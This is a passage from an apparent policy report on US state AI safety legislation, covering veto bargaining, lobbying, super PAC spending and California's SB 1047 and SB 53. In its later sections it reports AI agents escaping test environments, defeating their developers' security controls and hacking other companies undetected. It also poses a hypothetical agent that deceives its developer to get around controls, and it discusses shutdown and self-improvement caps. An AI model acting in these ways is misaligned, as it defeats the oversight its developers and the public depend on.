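### What veto counts leave out

As the bargaining model implies, veto counts leave out every bill that a veto threat stopped. This omission matters a great deal because there are so few AI bills. Counting Connecticut's two failed attempts to pass SB 2 as vetoes would raise the total from two vetoes among eight bills to four among ten. New York's counts are also misleading because chapter amendments let Hochul sign bills she might otherwise have vetoed. The RAISE Act counts as a signature even though she required major changes to it.

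Klarner and Karch's predictors also explain only the vetoes that bargaining failed to prevent. Divided government might increase vetoes partly because rival parties are worse at settling their differences beforehand. If so, it would predict vetoes better than it predicts how often governors stop bills by any means.

Veto messages give a governor's stated reasons, which may not be the decisive ones. CalMatters found that Newsom used nearly identical wording to veto four of Caballero's bills in 2025. The bills concerned a sales-tax exemption for hydrogen fuel, tax credits for medical equipment, grants for carbon dioxide removal and incentives for biomass power plants. A shared concern about cost could explain all four vetoes, but the standard wording doesn't show whether anything else influenced them, such as an agency's objection or a meeting with a company.

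A governor's later decisions are better evidence of why they vetoed a bill. If the governor signs a new bill that fixes the problem stated in the veto message and keeps the disputed duties, the objection was probably genuine. If the new bill fixes the problem but the governor still insists on removing those duties, the message probably did not give the full reason.

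## Records of AI bills, lobbying money and public opinion

Eight of the 11 AI bills on the survival scale reached a governor, but most state AI bills fail in the legislature. Researchers have counted enough bills to show roughly how many become law, what those laws contain and who votes against them.

### How many AI bills become law

The totals depend on what counts as an AI bill and when the count is taken. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and found 210, 20 of which had passed. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted bills in late June 2025, when many were still pending.

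Other datasets cover several years. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) used NCSL's list. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes a trimmed and updated version of NCSL's data, and Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) made its own count.

| Count | Period | Bills | Passed or became law | Share |
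|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | 2018–2022 | 181 | 27 | 15% |
| VCU | 2019–2024 | Nearly 900 | 142 | About 16% |
| UC Davis | 2020–2025 | 1,116 | 175 | 16% |
| MultiState | 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | 210 | 20 | About 9% |
| Brookings | 2025, to 27 June | 260 | 22 | 8% |

MultiState counts more AI laws in 2024 and 2025 alone than UC Davis counts in six years, so the counts can't be combined. But by every count, fewer than one bill in six became law. The share of bills enacted also varies by state. AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later* reports that across the five most common topics in 2025, Texas enacted more than a quarter of its 41 bills, while New York passed relatively few of its 76.

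The best count so far for 2026 comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the center's director, Brennen (2026), reports 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell from 39 to 29.

Three of the five AI safety bills on the survival scale became law, well above the one-in-six rate, but the scale includes only bills that got far enough to become famous. Brennen notes that a handful of states introduced bills like California's and New York's in 2026 and that only Illinois was about to enact one, so the true success rate is well below three in five.

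Vetoes are hard to identify in this research. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) sorts bills into passed, active and failed, so it groups vetoed bills with those defeated in committee. Vetoed bills are probably a small share of failed bills. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (Khan, Akengin and colleagues) models 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 in two stages: whether a bill gets a floor vote, and whether it then becomes law. It identifies referral to a specialist committee as the main barrier at the first stage and agreement between the parties as the decisive factor at the second. If these findings are right, committee chairs matter more to a typical AI bill than any other official.

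### Which provisions pass

Bills about the government's own use of AI pass most often. Denford and colleagues looked at 386 bills from 2025 and found that 44 of the 114 on responsible governance, or 38.6 percent, had passed by 20 October. Of the bills on transparency and trust, where a safety framework bill would most naturally belong, 15.5 percent had passed. Bills to protect individuals passed least often. Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills succeed because they meet little ideological resistance. These bills also cost AI companies very little, which would explain the result equally well.

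Most of the transparency bills had not failed either, with 80 percent still active. Many such bills fail because the legislative session ends before they pass. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examined 32 state bills on watermarking, the practice of putting a detectable mark in AI-generated content. Six became law. Most of the rejected bills in the whole sample, which also included federal bills, had lapsed at the end of a session.

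In 2026 states were most active on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Brennen counts more than 100 bills and 14 laws on them, six in states that Democrats fully control and eight in states that Republicans fully control. States also enacted at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI. Broad bills against algorithmic discrimination, like Colorado's original law, suffered a "near total collapse". An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 may have encouraged this shift, since it listed child safety among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states.

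Much less evidence exists on the separate duties inside a safety bill. Connecticut's SB 5 adopted only the whistleblower protections. These cost a company nothing until an employee complains, while an audit costs money every year and lets an outsider examine the company's work. That may be why audits were cut from California's bill, although Illinois later enacted them.

Denford and colleagues also identified kinds of state where AI bills get stuck, including rich states with Democratic-leaning electorates. They speculate that technology companies in those states persuade legislators to stall. This remains a guess, because their six variables cover income, poverty, workforce skills, business conditions and party, but not lobbying. Some of their other results conflict with this explanation. For example, states with stronger business conditions had fewer failed AI bills, which they attribute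 to companies helping to write better ones.

### Party, ideology and votes

Parinandi and colleagues collected more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 final-passage roll calls held between 2019 and 2022. Two coders read each bill and recorded whether it protected the public from misuse of AI or from discrimination. The other bills mostly promoted economic development.

Party and ideology predicted votes on the consumer-protection bills. The estimated probability of a yes vote was 99.8 percent for a Democrat and 84 percent for a Republican. Conservatives were less likely to vote yes even after controlling for party. Neither party nor ideology clearly predicted votes on the other bills.

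A 16-point gap rarely changes a result. In a chamber of 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, those probabilities give about 94 votes in favour. Roll calls also omit bills that leaders never scheduled for a vote.

Parinandi and colleagues also report that AI votes became more partisan over the four years, and did so faster than votes on other subjects. Their printed formula for party unity measures how lopsided each party's vote was and subtracts one figure from the other, so a vote with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against would score zero. Either the formula contains a misprint or the trend measures something other than partisan conflict. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) studies the same change through a survey of state legislators and case studies. It describes early AI policymaking as seemingly bipartisan and examines what triggered the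 partisan split.

Party mattered less in explaining which states adopted AI laws. Full Democratic control had a positive but weak association with adoption, and the governor's party had no clear association. High unemployment and inflation predicted fewer AI laws, perhaps because legislators feared seeming indifferent to jobs. Legislative professionalism did not predict which states introduced AI bills. In the study's supplement, *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, AI bills advanced less far in more professional legislatures, though the estimate is only weakly significant. This counts against the idea that AI bills come mainly from well-staffed legislatures, at least for the ordinary AI bills of 2018 to 2022.

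By 2026 the parties had converged on some subjects. Brennen found that 61 percent of Republican-controlled states and 69 percent of Democratic-controlled states had enacted an AI law by July. All three frontier safety laws, however, come from Democratic states.

According to *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, bills were significantly more likely to pass when their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Yet Wiener, Maroney and Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's HB 286, each lost a bill in a state their own party controlled, so belonging to the same party is a poor predictor of agreement on AI.

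### Lobbying in state capitols

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, business groups and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, but both chambers passed the bill. In New York, 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received supported the RAISE Act, as San Francisco Public Press reported, but the bill lost several main duties in the governor's office. Counts of supporters and opponents would have predicted neither outcome. They give a trade association and a two-person startup equal weight, and they reflect opinions sent to the legislature when the decision lay with the governor.

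Figures on state lobbying spending are less complete. According to California lobbying records reported by San Francisco Public Press, Anthropic, the only major AI company to endorse SB 53 publicly, spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. This spending may be an example of the constructive lobbying that Conley described.

Companies' requests to lawmakers are often secret. Wiener did not answer the newspaper's request for documents on his contacts with industry over SB 53. Legislative officials declined to release them, and California's open-records law exempts lawmakers' correspondence. Without those documents, outsiders can't compare a company's requests with the amendments, as they would need to do to show regulatory capture.

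Unanimous votes did not predict the fate of one related bill. In 2024, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal proposed fines of up to $1 million on social media companies that harmed children, and every vote on the bill was unanimous. Then the Senate Appropriations Committee lowered the fines and made the law harder to trigger, and Lowenthal shelved the bill. Pluribus News found that the committee's changes closely followed Meta's recommendations.

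### Super PACs

Spending on federal elections is easier to trace. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, a figure taken from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) puts the combined total for AI and cryptocurrency groups at $250 million.

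Two networks spent most of the AI money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Meta has groups of its own, which concentrate on California. Stan, San Francisco Public Press and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, give these figures:

| Group | Known backers | Known sums |
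|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025; just over $20 million left in November 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) | About $15 million on one House primary |
| Meta's two super PACs | Meta | $65 million received from Meta |

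These sums should not be added together because Meta's $65 million was contributed, while the $79 million was spent and excludes state races. In *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, Chenoweth (2026) found that groups on both sides of the regulation debate were also active in state races. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it went to elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

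AI companies fund both sides of this dispute. Public First, the best-funded campaign for stricter rules, gets much of its support from a frontier developer.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's combined total is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's other sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that the attacks were "focused solely and wholly" on Bores's AI bill.

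Bores lost in June 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The side supporting Bores spent nearly twice as much as the side attacking him. Given that and Lasher's position, the result doesn't clearly show that the industry punished a legislator for regulating it. Bores might have lost without any of the spending, or lost by more without Public First's help, but a single race can't show whether either is true.

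Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's two safety bills, also ran for Congress in 2026. His race is a poorer test of the punishment strategy because he had a long record on housing and other subjects, which gave voters many reasons unrelated to AI to choose or reject him.

The strategy is mainly meant to influence other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future copied this model from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that attacked a few opponents and rewarded allies in both parties. White argues that such groups get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them. Kalla and Broockman's argument about donations implies that this fear can also influence legislators whom the groups never spend money to support or oppose.

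The 2026 results should have reduced that fear. Stan reports that Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million in South Carolina's Senate race on Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. A high win rate from spending on safe seats is not evidence of influence. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

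KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reported that tech-funded groups mostly won in California state races by backing Democrats in safe districts. In one Assembly race, a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million to help Jackie Elward's opponent, but Elward made the money a campaign issue and won.

But the threat of campaign attacks may deter some legislators. Public First came to Bores's defence with $15 million, and a sponsor in a small state can't count on similar support. State legislative seats are also much cheaper to contest than seats in Congress. The attacks did not deter Illinois, where the legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, during the campaign against Bores, and the governor signed it the month after Bores lost. Any effect elsewhere would show up as bills that nobody introduces in 2027.

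### What the polls asked

Supporters of state AI safety laws often cite polling figures of 84 percent support in New York and 90 percent in Utah. San Francisco Public Press reported the New York figure as support for the RAISE Act but did not name the pollster or give the question or sample size. Readers can't tell whether the people polled knew what the bill would do.

*Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, a press release for Utah's HB 286 published by Utah Policy, reports that 90 percent of voters supported requiring AI developers to adopt safety and security protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children", and 76 percent strongly supported it. It also reports that 71 percent worried more that Utah would regulate AI too little than too much. The release omits the pollster's name and the number of people surveyed. It quotes two advocacy groups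 that favoured the bill, the Secure AI Project and Encode.

According to the release's subheading, 90 percent of voters "support the bill", but the question as summarised describes only a general requirement. It mentions protecting children, which few people would vote against, and leaves out costs, fines and opposing arguments. The sample size is unknown, but it matters less than the wording. With 500 respondents, the margin of error on a figure of 90 percent would be only about three points, while including the companies' objections in the question could change the result much more. Support is probably broad in both states, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

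### Why broad support may not count for much

Politicians care about how many votes an issue moves, which can differ greatly from how many people agree with them. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 90,000 favour an AI safety bill and 10,000 oppose it. If one supporter in 100 would switch candidates over the bill, a legislator who opposes it loses 900 votes. If one opponent in ten would switch, because they work in the industry or invest in it, a legislator who supports it loses 1,000, despite the bill's 90 percent support. Campaign money adds to the opponents' advantage, because it can pay for attacks on subjects that voters care about more.

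The AI groups' advertising suggests that they don't expect voters to choose candidates based on AI regulation. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Both appeal to party loyalty, whereas a group that thought its position on AI was popular would have reason to mention it.

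Voters do act on AI when it affects them directly. Stan reported that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day as the congressional elections. A data centre can raise a household's electricity bill and change the view from its window, and a ballot measure lets voters decide on it alone. The benefit of a frontier safety law is far less visible, and voters can judge the law only along with everything else a candidate stands for.

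AI safety may be starting to influence how people vote. Lasher campaigned on it, which suggests that at least one successful candidate thought it would win votes, and Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him had helped "to elevate the issue of AI". If more voters begin to base their votes on it, ignoring the same 90 percent support would become much riskier for a governor.

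## California: one bill vetoed, a narrower one signed

Governor Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed another Wiener bill on AI safety, SB 53, in September 2025. In September 2026, he asked state agencies how California could adopt several duties much like those in SB 1047. Lobbying counts predicted little about these decisions, but the bill texts, committee records and Newsom's documents show a good deal about what changed between them.

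### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included testing procedures and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill banned release if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm.

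From January 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents could include events that hurt nobody, such as an escape of a model's weights that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

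The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

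Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to cut them off. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the computing thresholds.

The most important duty in the vetoed bill was to take "reasonable care" against critical harms, because a court could have found a company's safety plan inadequate even if the company had followed it. Under SB 53, a company that follows a weak plan still complies.

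### Amendments, opponents and votes

Legislators had amended SB 1047 eight times by 3 July 2024, and not all of the amendments were meant to weaken it. In an analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding third-party audits from 2028 and removing a "limited duty exemption" for models whose developers could rule out dangerous capabilities. The version that passed required the audits from 2026.

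Meta was one of the bill's many opponents. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that the bill would make AI "less safe", endanger open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action led the campaign for the bill. The last two also sponsored SB 53.

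Meta's objections had some basis in the bill's text. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company that published its weights did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause critical harms, which is hard once anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards. The audits were also to begin a year before the deadline for the state regulations that would set the standards for auditors.

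The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate accepted the amended text 30–9 the next day. The Senate vote was three more than an override needs. An override in the Assembly takes 54 of the 80 votes, so the bill would have been six short there even if every supporter had been willing to defy Newsom.

### Testing the reasons for the veto

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In the veto message from the Office of the Governor of California, he made three main objections to the way SB 1047 would have acted:

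- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict rules to "even the most basic functions".
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

The first objection describes the bill accurately. The state could have updated the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million cost threshold could change only with inflation, so no update could have brought in a cheap model. SB 53 has the same gap, yet Newsom signed it. It uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day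 pose significant catastrophic risk, and left the matter to future legislation. So omitting small models was not enough to make Newsom veto a bill.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued at the time that this objection could not be sincere, since a broader bill would have been more likely to draw a veto. He noted that Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks earlier. He suggested instead that Newsom feared for the industry, that companies had lobbied successfully, or that Newsom was thinking of a presidential campaign. Newsom later signed a narrower bill, which supports Mowshowitz's doubts about the stated reason but doesn't show which of the three explanations is right.

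The second objection was partly about who should be regulated. SB 1047 placed duties on the company that trained a model. A retailer using that model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill unless it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Mowshowitz replied to Newsom that rules on particular uses can't prevent catastrophic misuse, because anyone with a sufficiently capable general-purpose model can use it for any purpose, and nobody can recall its weights once they are published.

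Newsom also had a reasonable case. The same model may be harmless in a chat window and dangerous in control of a power grid, and only the company that deploys it there knows about that use. After legislators removed the limited duty exemption, a developer also faced the full set of duties even for a model with no dangerous capabilities. But SB 53 again did not adopt the approach Newsom had recommended, since its duties also apply to the developer, whatever the model's use.

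The demand for evidence was the most defensible of the three objections. In 2024 there was little direct evidence that AI models could cause mass harm, and a duty of reasonable care is hard to apply when experts disagree about what care requires. But waiting for evidence can mean waiting until the harm occurs, and SB 1047's testing and reporting duties would have produced evidence. The demand for evidence was the only objection the state later addressed directly.

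### The expert report and the growth of SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that three academics would help lead work on AI safeguards: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, who served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing. The resulting group released its final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July to put many of the report's recommendations into law.

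The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37–0 before those amendments, when it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers, so that vote did not measure support for regulating frontier developers. When the bill returned in September with provisions on safety frameworks and incident reports, eight senators voted against it.

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made SB 53 stricter. It required annual third-party audits, citing the expert group's recommendation of outside assessment, but delayed them until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop. It also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, though not to have that ability. But it limited the bill to companies with revenue above $100 million, to spare start-ups.

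The committee's staff opened their analysis with an argument from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that acting early on weak evidence might prove useless but waiting for strong evidence might leave no time to act. They then quoted Newsom's 2024 veto message and presented SB 53 as a way to carry out his experts' advice. This made it harder for him to reject the bill on the same grounds.

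### What SB 53 lost in September 2025

The bill changed again on 5 September. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the main duties in three versions, including the July text with the committee's proposed amendments.

| Duty | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
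|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | No revenue test | Revenue above $100 million | Main duties only above $500 million |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Company's own published plan | Company's own published plan |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
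| Loss of control that injures nobody | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it damages property | Usually not reportable |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut the model down | Must say whether it can | No duty |
| Largest fine | 10 to 30 percent of training cost | $10 million | $1 million |

Wiener left the vetoed bill's liability for inadequate care out of SB 53 from the start. Legislators then removed the audits and the larger fine within two months, while the sponsor, the governor and the expert report stayed the same. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered company. Instead of publishing their assessments of risks from models they use in-house, companies send the state confidential summaries.

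A small edit to the definition of an incident narrowed what developers must report. The July text would have required a developer to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. The September text required a report only if someone died or was injured as a result. If an AI agent escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers, costing that company $5 million, the July text would have covered this as a loss of control that caused financial damage. The signed law would cover it only if the model also deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

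The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed SB 53 in July and were still listed as opponents in September. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's list of cuts is unusually direct evidence, because official staff wrote it and gave the opponents' concerns as the reason for the cuts. But it doesn't match each cut to the group that wanted it, or show whether Newsom's office had asked for any of them.

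In 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the trade groups' case against audits from their letter on a later bill. They wanted auditors to be certified professionals bound by recognised standards, and said the field barely existed. That was a fair description, but it doesn't explain why the audit requirement had to be removed in 2025, since it would not have started until 2030, a date the committee had chosen to give the field time to develop.

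Like SB 53, California bills on companion chatbots (SB 243) and bias in health care AI (SB 503) lost the audit requirements in their early drafts, according to the same analysis. By July 2026, the state had enacted no AI audit requirement despite "numerous attempts". This pattern is closer to the repeated shift that Carpenter and Moss require before calling something capture, and it went against the advice of the governor's own experts. However, evidence that companies sought each of these cuts is still missing.

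The committee listed Anthropic among SB 53's supporters in September. With that endorsement, Newsom could point to a frontier developer willing to say that the rules were workable. The endorsement is weaker evidence about the duties that SB 53 had lost, because by then the bill had no audits and a fine that a large developer could easily afford. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law would add little to its costs and would hold its competitors to a similar practice.

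### Auditors, a "kill switch" and a new governor

In 2026 the legislature took up the trade groups' complaint that nobody had decided who counted as a qualified auditor. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence. Newsom signed both bills in early September, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

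SB 813 is related to Ball's proposal for private governance, in which certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits. The July draft offered much less protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system would be relevant evidence but would not settle the case. The draft also had a new commission write standards. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the commission too small for such a wide subject. TechNet opposed the bill and warned of conflicting state rules. The Senate had nevertheless passed it 31–7.

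Newsom went further on 18 September. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* sped up work on the two new laws and gave agencies until 16 November to advise him on four possible changes:

- placing independent verification organizations on-site in large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits;
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk reports that SB 53 requires;
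- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more losses of control.

Legislators had cut audits and narrowed incident reporting in SB 53 a year earlier, and the kill switch resembles the shutdown duty in SB 1047. Newsom wrote in the order that people had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons, and that AI agents had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the agents came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher had also resigned from Anthropic that month with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and several industry leaders had endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

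The order imposed no new duties on AI companies. Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November, and they were stricter than SB 1047 in several respects. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It should also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

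SB 1047 had no equivalent of that cap, and it left shutdown decisions to the developer unless the attorney general won a court order. It also applied only to very expensive models. A baseline for all AI companies would address Newsom's 2024 objection about small models.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether these ideas become law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators introduced the first bills on 7 December, including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two others: AB 1, by Bauer-Kahan with the Assembly speaker as co-author, which would build on SB 53, and SB 27, which would limit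 how much computing power developers can devote to AI research.

### What changed besides the bill

SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same sponsor and went to the same governor. Democrats controlled the legislature both times, and its staff and session length barely changed. The industry's importance to the state didn't change much either. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he noted that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies were based in California, and he cited the same figure in the 2026 order. Because none of these factors differed much, they are unlikely to explain the different outcomes.

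More than the bill changed between the veto and the signing. By September 2025, Newsom had an expert report, one frontier developer publicly supported the bill, and a new president was in office. With at least four differences between the two cases, comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Two other comparisons come closer. Comparing SB 53 in July and September 2025 holds the experts and the political setting nearly constant, which isolates the effect of opposition in the legislature. Comparing 2024 with 2026 puts similar duties before the same governor under different circumstances.

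The bill's content is the best-supported explanation for the 2025 signature. SB 53 had no duty of reasonable care, no ban on release and no shutdown requirement, and its audit requirement was removed before it reached Newsom. In the veto bargaining model, a sponsor who learns from a veto returns with a weaker bill, and the governor signs it without having changed his views. The evidence doesn't show which missing duty mattered most. Newsom might have signed SB 53 with its 2030 audits still in place, in which case legislators didn't need to remove them.

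Opponents' lobbying clearly influenced SB 53, because the committee's staff said so, but its influence on Newsom is harder to establish. In 2024 opponents lost in both chambers, and then Newsom vetoed the bill. That fits the theory that a company gains more by persuading one governor than many legislators, but it would also fit if Newsom already disliked the bill. No public record shows what companies told him before either decision. Lobbying alone doesn't explain 2026, when he asked for advice on the audits that trade groups had resisted.

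A governor who vetoes a bill for lack of evidence, commissions a report and then receives a bill based on it has a respectable reason to sign. The timing supports this explanation, since Wiener added the frontier duties three weeks after the report came out. But Newsom chose when to commission the report and who would lead it, so he may have already decided to sign a milder bill. The audits were also later dropped, even though the committee had relied on the report's advice when adding them. The report seems to have helped a bill pass without determining how strict it would be.

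The escapes and hacks of 2026 are the most likely cause of Newsom's reversal on shutdowns and incident reports. He named them in the order, which he issued within weeks of the public alarm, and asked for the reporting definition to cover them. They can't be why he signed SB 53 a year earlier, and they probably weren't the only reason for the auditor laws, because SB 813 had already passed the Senate by July. The companies' position also changed around the time of the incidents. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and for the power to block unsafe releases, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's audit bill. So when Newsom acted in September, he was asking for things that some of the industry already accepted.

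Newsom was already widely expected to run for president when he vetoed SB 1047, so national ambition alone can't explain why he later supported stricter rules. Ambition might have led him to veto the bill in 2024, when donors and technology companies were following the issue most closely, and to support stricter rules in 2026, when the public was alarmed. An explanation that fits either decision is hard to test. He does seem to have had a national audience in mind for the November release, since he presented California's plan in Washington and contrasted it with President Trump's approach. He also risked little by recommending strict rules, because another governor would have to sign the bills and deal with the companies' reaction.

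Federal inaction helps explain why California acted at all, but not why it enacted a disclosure law in 2025 and considered a shutdown power in 2026. In the 2024 veto message, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress", and pointed to guidance that a federal AI safety institute was preparing. In the 2026 order he wrote that federal action was not coming. This may have made him readier to act, but Congress had passed no frontier safety law in 2024 either. However, in June 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft bill under which licensed independent verification organizations would check large developers twice a year.

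## New York and Illinois: two states build on California's text

In January 2026, Newsom called SB 53 "a template for the nation" and said New York had adopted California's approach, San Francisco Public Press reported. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Hochul had most of it replaced with SB 53's text. Illinois then started from the same text and added the annual audits that California had dropped.

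### The bill New York's legislature passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan and Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. When Bores introduced it in March 2025, he wrote that AI labs should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The sponsors had removed the audits and the whistleblower protections before the final votes, according to MultiState. Bores's office said that New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section, but that doesn't explain why the audits were removed.

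*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the text that passed. The bill applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent a total of more than $100 million on computing power for such models. It also covered "distilled" models, which developers train on the output of a larger model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A developer had to publish a safety protocol, give state officials a fuller copy on request, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

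Two further duties resembled those in SB 1047. The developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also could not release a model that posed such a risk.

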